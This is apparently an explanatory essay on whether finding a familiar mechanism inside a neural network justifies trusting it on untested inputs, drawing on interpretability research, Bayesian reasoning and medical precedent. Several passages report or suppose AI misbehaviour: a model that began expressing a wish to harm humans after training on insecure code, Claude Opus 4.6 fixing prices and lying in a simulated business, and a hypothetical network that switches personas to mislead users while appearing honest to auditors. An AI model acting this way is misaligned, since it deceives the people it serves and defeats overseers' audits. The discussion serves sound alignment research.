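# Does recognising a mechanism inside an AI model justify trusting the model elsewhere?

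## What it means to recognise a mechanism inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how the processes inside a trained AI model produce its behaviour. Researchers record the numbers a model computes between input and output, change some of them, and try to work out what method the model follows. Sometimes the method is one that people already know from a textbook or from their own practice. This is reassuring because the model seems to do the job the way a competent person would, so people expect it to do the job properly in cases nobody has examined. That expectation goes beyond what the researchers observed, so it needs a separate argument.

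### Models learn methods that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which there can be billions. Developers write a training procedure that makes small, repeated adjustments to the parameters until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than choosing the parameters themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who can read the source code of an ordinary sorting program can see how it will treat a longer list, but people have to reconstruct a trained network's method from its parameters.

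A model may not use the method a person would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes image models that rely on an elephant's hide more than its shape, or on the fingers of the angler holding up a fish. It also describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Instead of adding and carrying as people would, the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

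A mechanism consists of the internal parts of a model and the steps by which they turn an input into an output. Researchers describe these parts at several scales. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that they label with a human concept, such as "the colour red". Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour in a way that matches the concept.

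To find features in bulk, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a short list of features from a large dictionary. The training penalises both errors in this representation and heavy use of the dictionary. The features have no names at first, so people or other language models look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and propose a label.

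A circuit is a small set of connected parts said to carry out one task inside a larger model. One well-studied circuit continues repeated text. Given A, B, C, A, B, it predicts C. An early part marks each position with the symbol just before it, so the position of C is marked "B". A later part then finds the position marked "B" and copies the symbol there.

Ablation means disabling part of a model to see how its output changes. Researchers might replace the part's activity with zeros, an average, or activity from another input. If the behaviour breaks down, it depended on that part. If the behaviour persists when they disable everything else, that part was sufficient. Small circuits seldom pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation.

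### From a sorting circuit to a forecast

Imagine a network that sorts lists of numbers. Inspectors test it on many lists of up to 20 items, none with a repeated number, and it sorts them all. Inside, they find a circuit that compares two neighbouring items and swaps them if the left one is larger. Repeating this puts the list in order, a procedure programmers know as bubble sort. When the inspectors disable the circuit, the sorting fails. They have found a familiar mechanism, meaning one that people recognise because it resembles a strategy or concept they already know.

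What they would like to conclude takes four steps:

1. On certain inputs, the network uses this mechanism.
2. The mechanism resembles a strategy that people know.
3. People who use that strategy do well in other situations.
4. So the network will do well in those situations too.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that it will often be infeasible to test a system on every input it may receive, and that knowing how its parts work together lets people anticipate what it will do with new ones. Even for the task of sorting 20 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are about 10<sup>39</sup> possible input lists. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which identified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers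 then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

CLIP is good evidence that knowledge of a model's internal parts can support a forecast. But that forecast was of a failure, and it was based on what the neurons do rather than on any resemblance to human practice. The four-step argument relies on such a resemblance, and its evidence of success comes from people. Sharkey and colleagues set a stricter test. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, the inspectors have only a promising hypothesis about lists of 200 until they have used it to predict something.

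### Faithful, plausible, and how much of the behaviour

First, the bubble-sort explanation may not be true of the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Bubble sort is highly plausible to anyone who has taken a programming course, but their familiarity with it isn't evidence that the network uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case, since the judge believes it. They would also keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, because asking people whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility.

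It must also be possible for the explanation to fail the check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition of explaining anything. It cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stayed the same after researchers scrambled the model's parameters, which means those methods could not have been describing the model.

Matching a model's outputs is weak evidence that an explanation describes its mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations that give the same outputs as the model from explanations that follow the same steps. Every correct sorting method gives the same output on every list, so an inspector who guessed "merge sort" would match the network's answers perfectly, even though the network uses a quite different procedure. Ablation provides more evidence about the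 steps because it shows that the answers depend on the swapping circuit.

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour, on stated inputs, that an explanation accounts for. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it by ablating the parts in question on each input and counting how often the result changes by more than a chosen threshold. If ablating the swapping circuit spoils the output for 900 of 1,000 test lists, coverage is 90 per cent, and something else in the network is handling the other hundred. Even 100 per cent coverage on lists of up to 20 items would not establish coverage on lists of 200. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary from one region of inputs to another, so the bubble-sort explanation could be accurate for short lists and wrong for long ones.

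### Lists of 200, repeated items and other tasks

Suppose the story is faithful and covers every list the inspectors tried. They found and checked the mechanism on lists of up to 20 different numbers, so those lists are the tested inputs. A list of 200 is a new kind of input because it differs systematically from the tested ones.

An ordinary bubble sort program works on a list of any length because it repeats its rounds of swaps until the list is in order. The inspectors recognised the swap, but the swap alone doesn't guarantee a sorted list. If the largest number starts at the front of a 20-item list, it has to move 19 places, one swap at a time. In a 200-item list, it has to move 199. A network with 24 layers that performs one round of swaps per layer, moving each number at most one place, can sort the shorter list but not the longer one, even though every swap it makes is correct.

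The inspectors' lists also don't show how the network handles repeated numbers. "Exchange the pair if the left one is larger" and "exchange the pair unless the left one is smaller" give the same results on any list without repeats, and the inspectors used only such lists. Given two 7s side by side, the second rule exchanges them every time. The list still ends up sorted if the network runs a fixed number of rounds, but a network that stops only after a round with no exchanges would never stop.

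Real sorting networks have the same weakness. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of ten numbers without repeats. It writes out the sorted list one number at a time, without swapping, by copying the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. A person might sort a hand of cards in much the same way. But followed exactly, this rule skips the second 7 in any list that has two, because the second 7 is not larger than the first.

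One experiment on longer lists comes close to the invented case. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) begin from what they call a recurring hope of the field, that networks will "rediscover familiar algorithms". They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different numbers, varying only the random starting values of the parameters. Every network learned to sort lists of that length perfectly. They then ablated the second attention layer, which gathers information from other positions in the list. Some networks still made no mistakes, but the accuracy of the others, which needed both layers, fell to almost zero. Only the networks that needed both layers could almost perfectly sort lists longer than those they were trained on.

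The one-layer solution cannot sort a run of consecutive numbers, even a short one. Such runs are so rare among random lists of 16, the tested length, that its measured accuracy was still perfect. They become more common in longer lists drawn from the same range, because the items lie closer together. Both solutions fit the description "look for the next larger number". The one-layer networks do attend mostly to the right item, but they also attend to some of the larger ones nearby. Someone who relied on the description alone would have recognised it in both groups and been wrong about the one-layer networks.

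These are tiny networks on a clean task. The researchers also left out the signals that normally tell a transformer each item's position because, in their view, a network using them could not handle longer lists at all. The experiment therefore shows that a familiar description can fit two mechanisms that perform differently on longer lists, but not how often this happens in large models. It also supports inspection, since a single well-chosen ablation separated the networks that would handle longer lists from those that would not.

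Suppose the invented network can also do an unrelated task, such as picking out the dates in a letter. The inspectors never examined the parts that do this, and finding the swapping circuit gives no direct evidence about them. It might be indirect evidence, if training that produces one sensible method tends to produce others, but the question is then how much one find should raise our confidence. Gatmiry and colleagues give some reason to keep that increase small. When they repeated their experiment on the closely related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that relied on one attention layer performed better on longer lists.

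### What the inspectors are trusting

"We can trust it" could mean several things. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to keep a particular contract in a particular context, and that the contract should be explicit.

The inspectors might mean that they trust this answer, the 12-item list on the screen, to be in the right order. Finding the circuit helps here because they tested it on lists of this kind and can check that it was at work on this one, though they could also just read the list. They might mean that they trust this skill on new inputs, such as lists of 200 or lists with repeats. Or they might mean that they trust the whole model, including how it handles dates in letters and whatever else it may do in use. People tend to cite the same circuit diagram in support of all three, though it bears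 directly only on the first.

Jacovi and Miller call the reassurance that comes from familiarity "intrinsic trust". It arises when a user has understood the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. A user can easily feel the match with bubble sort, but intrinsic trust also requires them to understand the model's reasoning on the inputs where they will rely on it.

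Jacovi and Miller consider trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the model is, and measuring their trust again. Suppose someone secretly damages the network so that it fails on every list longer than 20 items but works as before on the rest. Inspectors who look at short lists see the same circuit and the same correct answers, so their confidence about lists of 200 items doesn't change. That confidence was therefore unwarranted before the damage too, even if the undamaged network sorts 200 items correctly. Jacovi and Miller accept this consequence, writing that trust of this kind in a trustworthy model "will not be betrayed, even though it is unwarranted".

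Some researchers would count the lucky inspectors' trust as appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, but notes that the literature often ties it to a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it does perform. The inspectors' trust meets that definition, but the same reasoning would have made them equally confident in a network that fails, as the two groups of sorting transformers show, and they could not have used it to tell which network they had. To justify their confidence, they need a check that could give a different result for the damaged network, such as running some lists of 200 or tracing what makes the rounds of swapping stop. Any standard for what an inspector may claim has to require a check of this kind.

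## What finding a mechanism does to the odds

The inspectors in the sorting example have found a swapping circuit but haven't yet tried a longer list. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to work out how much finding the circuit should change the probability that the network will sort one. They list the possibilities, give each a probability, and then raise or lower it according to how likely they would be to find the circuit if that possibility were true.

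### Three possibilities and a test

Three possibilities matter here:

- A: the familiar mechanism governs all inputs.
- B: it governs the tested inputs, and something else takes over on the rest.
- C: there is no such mechanism, and the inspectors have misread the network.

Suppose the inspectors start with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Under A and B the circuit exists, and they have a 0.9 chance of finding it. Under C it doesn't, but they still have a 0.1 chance of "finding" it, because a search can turn up a convincing but meaningless pattern. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they only illustrate the reasoning.

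| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of the find | After the find | Chance of passing a test on new inputs | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: governs all inputs | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B: governs tested inputs only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| C: no such mechanism | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The revised probabilities come from multiplying each starting value by the chance of the find in that case. This gives 0.36 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.02 for C, which add up to 0.74. Dividing each by 0.74 makes them sum to one, and A comes out at about 0.49.

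So A has become more likely, but only because C has become less likely. A and B are still equally likely, because the inspectors searched on the tested inputs, where A and B describe the same parts doing the same work. Even a perfect search on those inputs could only rule out C, which would leave A at 0.5.

Finding the mechanism changes the forecast only slightly. Suppose the network has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test on new kinds of input if the familiar mechanism governs everything, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise, since whatever else is at work might happen to handle those inputs. Before the search, the inspectors should have put the chance of a pass at 56 per cent. After finding the mechanism, they should put it at 62 per cent, a rise of six percentage points.

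Running the test shifts the odds much more than finding the mechanism did. If the network passes, the probability of A rises to 0.75, and the odds of A against B go from one to one to about three to one. If it fails, the probability of A drops to 0.06. A second pass would raise the probability of A to 0.90, provided the second test is new in a different way from the first. Ten more lists of 200 items would mostly repeat the first test.

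The test has to be one that the network would probably fail if B were true. A list of 21 items is technically new, but a network that handles 20 will probably handle 21, whether or not it can handle 200. If B and C each gave a 0.9 chance of passing, a pass would raise the probability of A only slightly, to about 0.50.

Inspection can also separate A from B if the inspectors look for something that would differ between them. Recognising the swap doesn't separate them, but finding out what switches the circuit on, or how many rounds it can run, might. The ablation by Gatmiry and colleagues was informative because its result differed between the two groups of sorting networks. A circuit diagram that would look the same under A and B can't help tell them apart, however detailed it is.

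### What the resemblance adds

Inspectors who found an unfamiliar circuit could do the same calculation up to the 0.95, the chance that the network passes if this circuit governs everything. For bubble sort, they can take that number from a textbook. Programmers have proved that the procedure sorts any list if it runs for enough rounds, and they know how many rounds are enough. The main advantage of recognising a mechanism is that inspectors can draw on decades of other people's experience with it.

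What is known about the strategy applies to the network only if the network shares whatever made the strategy reliable. The 24-layer network makes the same swap but can't keep going for as long as the method requires. The inspectors could have learned of this requirement from the textbook, but they were reassured because they remembered only that the method works. If the right figure for passing was 0.5 instead of 0.95, even a pass would raise A only to 0.61.

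Basing expectations of a model on people is riskier than basing them on a textbook, because people's strategies come with other abilities. A bookkeeper who adds up a grocery bill will usually notice if the total comes to four million pounds. Adding and noticing are separate skills, but we so rarely see one without the other that we credit both to the method. A network can have only one of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions language models that state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 despite being generally advanced at mathematics, whereas a person that good at mathematics would almost certainly compare the two numbers correctly.

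### Searchers find what they can recognise

The figure of 0.1 for the chance of finding a circuit that isn't there may be much too low. A researcher who studies how language models change during training told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people usually look inside a finished model for an efficient description of what is going on, "and then you impose your explanations on top of that". If researchers look for a mechanism they can name, they will tend to find one, even when it isn't there.

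Finding a familiar mechanism is strong evidence only if the inspectors would be unlikely to report one that isn't there. If the chance of a false find is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the find raises A only to 0.44. At 0.9, the inspectors would be just as likely to report a familiar mechanism whether or not there was one, so A would stay at 0.40. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, therefore want researchers to test each finding against explicit rival explanations of the same data.

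The tools have biases of this kind built in. People often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the label describes those inputs and can miss how the feature affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its neurons (the individual units that make up a network's layers) pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

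The same habit can hide B. Suppose a team studies ten behaviours of a model, recognises the method behind two, and publishes only those two. Both accounts may be accurate, but a reader who sees only them will think the model works in familiar ways, even though the team didn't recognise the method behind the other eight. A team that finds a familiar strategy behind part of a single behaviour may also stop looking for a second strategy that handles the remaining cases.

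Researchers can recognise mechanisms they didn't already know. They worked out how one network uses waves to add numbers as on a clock face, a method nobody would have guessed in advance. But it took them longer to see, and a survey of the mechanisms people have understood so far will contain too many easy ones.

### An argument for better starting odds

The best argument for extending trust is that A should start with a higher probability than B. That would be right if there were some general reason to think that networks don't switch to a different mechanism on new inputs. If A starts at 0.6 and B and C at 0.2 each, the same finding raises A to 0.73, and a passed test then raises it to about 0.90.

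Marks and two colleagues offer a reason of this kind for language models. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their persona selection model, which they credit largely to earlier writers, begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The network can better predict what a character in a story will do, or what someone on a web forum will write next, if it represents that person's beliefs, aims and temperament. So it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. On this view, the further training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

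If that is right, what we know about people is relevant to predicting the Assistant's behaviour. Someone who cheats in one setting is more likely to cheat in another, so a trait that auditors find in the Assistant, unlike a sorting circuit, is some evidence of how it will behave in situations they haven't examined.

Some of the evidence comes from training experiments. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the code suggests about the person writing it. Adding a security flaw that nobody asked for suggests malice, while supplying one on request suggests helpfulness. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names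 answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

Evidence also comes from inside models. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew more active in models that had picked up this kind of broad misbehaviour. Strengthening the feature made the misbehaviour worse, and suppressing the feature reduced it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training documents, so the new training seems to have moved the model towards a type of character it already represented. Lu and others found a direction in models' internal activity with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. This direction exists before the models are trained to be assistants. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder built on a pre-trained network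 usually still works on the finished assistant.

Marks and colleagues are hopeful about alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has undesired goals or hidden behaviours. They expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors would know roughly what to look for. Auditors could use the many examples of human deceit in the training documents to locate the model's representation of deceit. And because the network has to represent the character it is playing, a bad trait may show up in its activity while the model runs. Later work from Anthropic's fellowship programme fits this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that further training reuses the functions neurons had after pre-training, and that looking at neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered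 models.

This is a good argument for auditing, but it supports trust less than it first seems, because a familiar character can be bad. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations, both of which are human things to do. If the theory is true, auditors have a better chance of recognising danger, and the insecure-code result shows how far a bad trait can spread from a narrow beginning. The theory also concerns what the Assistant is inclined to do, not how well it does it. Marks and colleagues attribute the 9.11 mistake to the limited abilities of the underlying network, which can fail to portray a competent character. So the theory doesn't help us judge whether a network can sort 200 items.

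Marks and colleagues themselves raise one of the main doubts about the evidence. Representations that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns afterwards, in which case researchers would see mostly the reused ones and conclude that reuse is the rule. Marks and colleagues call this form of the selection effect a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see. They cite a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of the features were specific to models after further training. Even a small share can matter to auditors, because the features of this kind found so far often concern refusing requests or responding to false information. The count also excludes any features that the tools could not pick out.

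The other doubt is whether the network has aims beyond those of the character. People who worry about AI often picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the mask is the Assistant, and the monster has aims of its own and could take the mask off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between and don't claim to know which is right.

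In one of their in-between cases, which is awkward for auditors, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob isn't lying, because he doesn't know about them. An auditor who searched Bob for the familiar signs of deceit would find none, though the system as a whole is misleading its users. This is another form of possibility B, because the character is honest on the tested inputs and the auditor never saw the switch.

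Their experiments don't settle the matter. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disprefers. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue in the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads", the result that led to the preferred task, a probability of 88 per cent, and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the pre-trained network typically gave heads and tails about equal odds. So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't speaking. Believers in the shoggoth can take this as a sign that the network itself has acquired preferences, while those who favour the operating system can say that one character's traits have spread to the others.

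The balance could also shift if developers do much more training after pre-training. Marks and colleagues expect this would give networks more room to develop goals that belong to no character. Systems trained from scratch to play chess and Go became superhuman without human examples to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona. Developers greatly expanded training after pre-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse, though they describe that as an intuitive impression.

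### How much of a network people can read

All of this assumes that people can understand what they find. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who distinguish explanations that match a model's outputs from those that follow its steps, call this assumption explanatory optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal causes, can succeed only if the conjecture is true.

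By contrast, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into pieces people can manage. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried something similar with chess, giving grandmasters puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, a system that taught itself the game. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how completely.

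Even if explanatory optimism is true, it doesn't make mechanisms familiar. A person may fully understand AlphaZero's idea and still have no experience of how players who rely on it do elsewhere. A new mechanism, even an understandable one, lacks the track record that made bubble sort reassuring, and researchers would have to build one through testing.

In October 2026 a public argument began over how readable neural networks are. Anthropic (2023) had set out the older view, that single neurons are poor units to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This was a large part of why researchers turned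 to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate those concepts.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He had helped to find some of the original examples, and now thinks that ordinary design flaws made the late layers of Inception v1 hard to read. After he improved the design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

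In Cammarata's account, a neuron that seems to respond to a jumble of things often does so because of how it developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Someone who saw only the final state might call the neuron incoherent. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single thing.

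Others have since added support. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time, and that short descriptions capture them and help predict when they will activate. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron serves two unrelated facts, but it adds the same concept, "John", each time. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference, and the need for it is much greater in the shared channel that carries information between layers than in the neurons.

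Critics were less impressed, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress directly (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

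Combinations are the difficulty, because a model uses so many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) and switched off the rest. In the sections of the network that they thinned out, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit on error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without breaks to look through the neurons the largest model uses for a single token.

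So a person may well be able to understand each neuron but still not the network as a whole, at least not unaided. In the same way, someone can read every word of a tax code without knowing how two of its provisions interact.

Readability would still be valuable, because it could help us find out whether another mechanism takes over on new inputs, which recognising a circuit does not. The parts of any such mechanism are already in the network. Suppose a search of the parameters would find a second mechanism, if there was one, four times out of five and never raised a false alarm. If the search found nothing, the odds of A against B would rise from one to one to five to one, even though we had tested no new inputs. If it would find a second mechanism only one time in five, the odds would rise only to 1.25 to one. Hilton's figure suggests that we should assume an even weaker search for a whole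 model. Shone and Dunlap's audits suggest that a search can do better when we can compare the model with an earlier version and the change between the two is fairly small.

### Carrying a mechanism from one setting to another

Biologists and doctors have faced the same difficulty for much longer. They learn how something works in a rat, or in one group of patients, and then have to decide whether it works the same way elsewhere.

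The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), distinguishes how-possibly explanations from how-actually ones. The first describe parts that could produce a phenomenon if they were present and arranged in the right way, and the second describe the parts that do produce it. Bubble sort was a how-possibly explanation of the network's behaviour as soon as someone thought of it, and researchers needed ablations and other interventions to show that it was anything more. But even a how-actually explanation covers the system only in the conditions that researchers examined, so moving from "possibly" to "actually" addresses C but not B.

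Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, calls the remaining problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a conclusion about rats to humans, researchers have to know that the mechanism is similar in humans in the relevant respects. But finding that out seems to require studying the mechanism in humans, and anyone who had done so thoroughly would no longer need the rats. Likewise, if the inspectors knew how the network processes lists of 200 well enough to be sure that the circuit works the same way there, they wouldn't have to infer anything from lists of 20.

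Steel thinks a method he calls comparative process tracing can avoid this problem. Researchers work out the mechanism in an animal, then check humans only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which causes liver cancer in rats but which mice strongly resist. In both animals, the liver turns the substance into a dangerous form in a similar way, but mice then neutralise that form much more effectively. Humans resemble rats at this second stage, so researchers can conclude that rats are the better guide without comparing everything else about the three species.

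For the sorting network, the corresponding stages are the one that ends the rounds of swapping and the one that handles equal numbers. Checking those two would take far less work than understanding how the network deals with every long list. But the method depends on knowing in advance where differences are likely to arise. Biologists have some idea where to look because they have compared many species and know their common ancestry. People who inspect neural networks have a much shorter record to draw on, and for a large language model they may have little idea which stage to check.

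Medical researchers once confirmed a mechanism in each patient and still drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong place, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths and prescribed them widely.

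The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned only those in whom it did to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for much of the difference.

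The doctors were right about what the drugs did to the extra beats. The deaths probably happened because these drugs also slow the electrical signal through the heart, and in damaged or blood-starved muscle a slow signal can circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. The doctors could not have learned this by watching the extra beats disappear, because the beats disappeared in the patients who went on to die as well as in those who lived.

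CAST is a precedent for one kind of mistake, but it doesn't show how common that mistake is. People remember it because the outcome was shocking, and a drug that works as expected from its mechanism doesn't become a cautionary tale. The investigators also knew which outcome mattered and could count it, an advantage that auditors of AI models often lack.

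## Experiments on how explanations change reliance on a model's answers

The inspectors of the sorting network are more confident because they have seen how it works. Ordinary users respond similarly when a program explains its answer, and researchers have studied this in many experiments. In a typical experiment, everyone gets the same task and the same answers from a model, but only some people, chosen at random, also get explanations. Any systematic difference between the two groups' decisions therefore comes from the explanations.

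Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. An explanation that only made people more trusting would reduce wrongful rejections but increase overreliance, so a good experiment includes some wrong answers and analyses people's responses to them separately.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of people about to use the machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed if given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the reason was "because I'm in a rush". But 93 per cent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. Researchers use the term "placebic" for explanations like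 this, which have the form of a reason but contain no information.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations about calories and nutritional values, along with a figure for how certain the app was.

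Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people did in each of the groups that got empty or real explanations. Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real ones. The study did not test whether they actually understood, for example by asking them to predict the app's next recommendation.

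With ten people per group, a difference of zero versus four could be chance, and Eiband and colleagues described their results but didn't test them statistically. There was also no correct lunch, so choosing the salad was compliance but not necessarily overreliance.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants saw a model's guess first, and some also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. The guesses always came from the same good model, but there were three kinds of heat map. Sound ones came from that model and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Spurious ones came from another model, which the researchers had trained on altered photographs so that it also relied on the background. Random ones marked patches near the edge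 of the picture and were not based on any model.

People guessing ages on their own were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the model's guess cut this to 8.4 years. Adding a heat map made no significant difference, whether the map was sound (8.0 years), spurious (8.5) or random (8.7). The faulty maps also didn't make people move significantly further from the model's guess. Participants rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were, giving the sound maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it anyway because the ages sounded mostly right. For another group, the researchers left out the heat maps and introduced the model as a teammate called Pat. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the sound maps.

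The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the results are compatible with random maps moving people's guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's. Still, for these participants, the plausibility of an explanation depended only weakly on its faithfulness. A heat map that had nothing to do with the face scored less than a point below one that showed what the model had used.

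### Accepting more of everything

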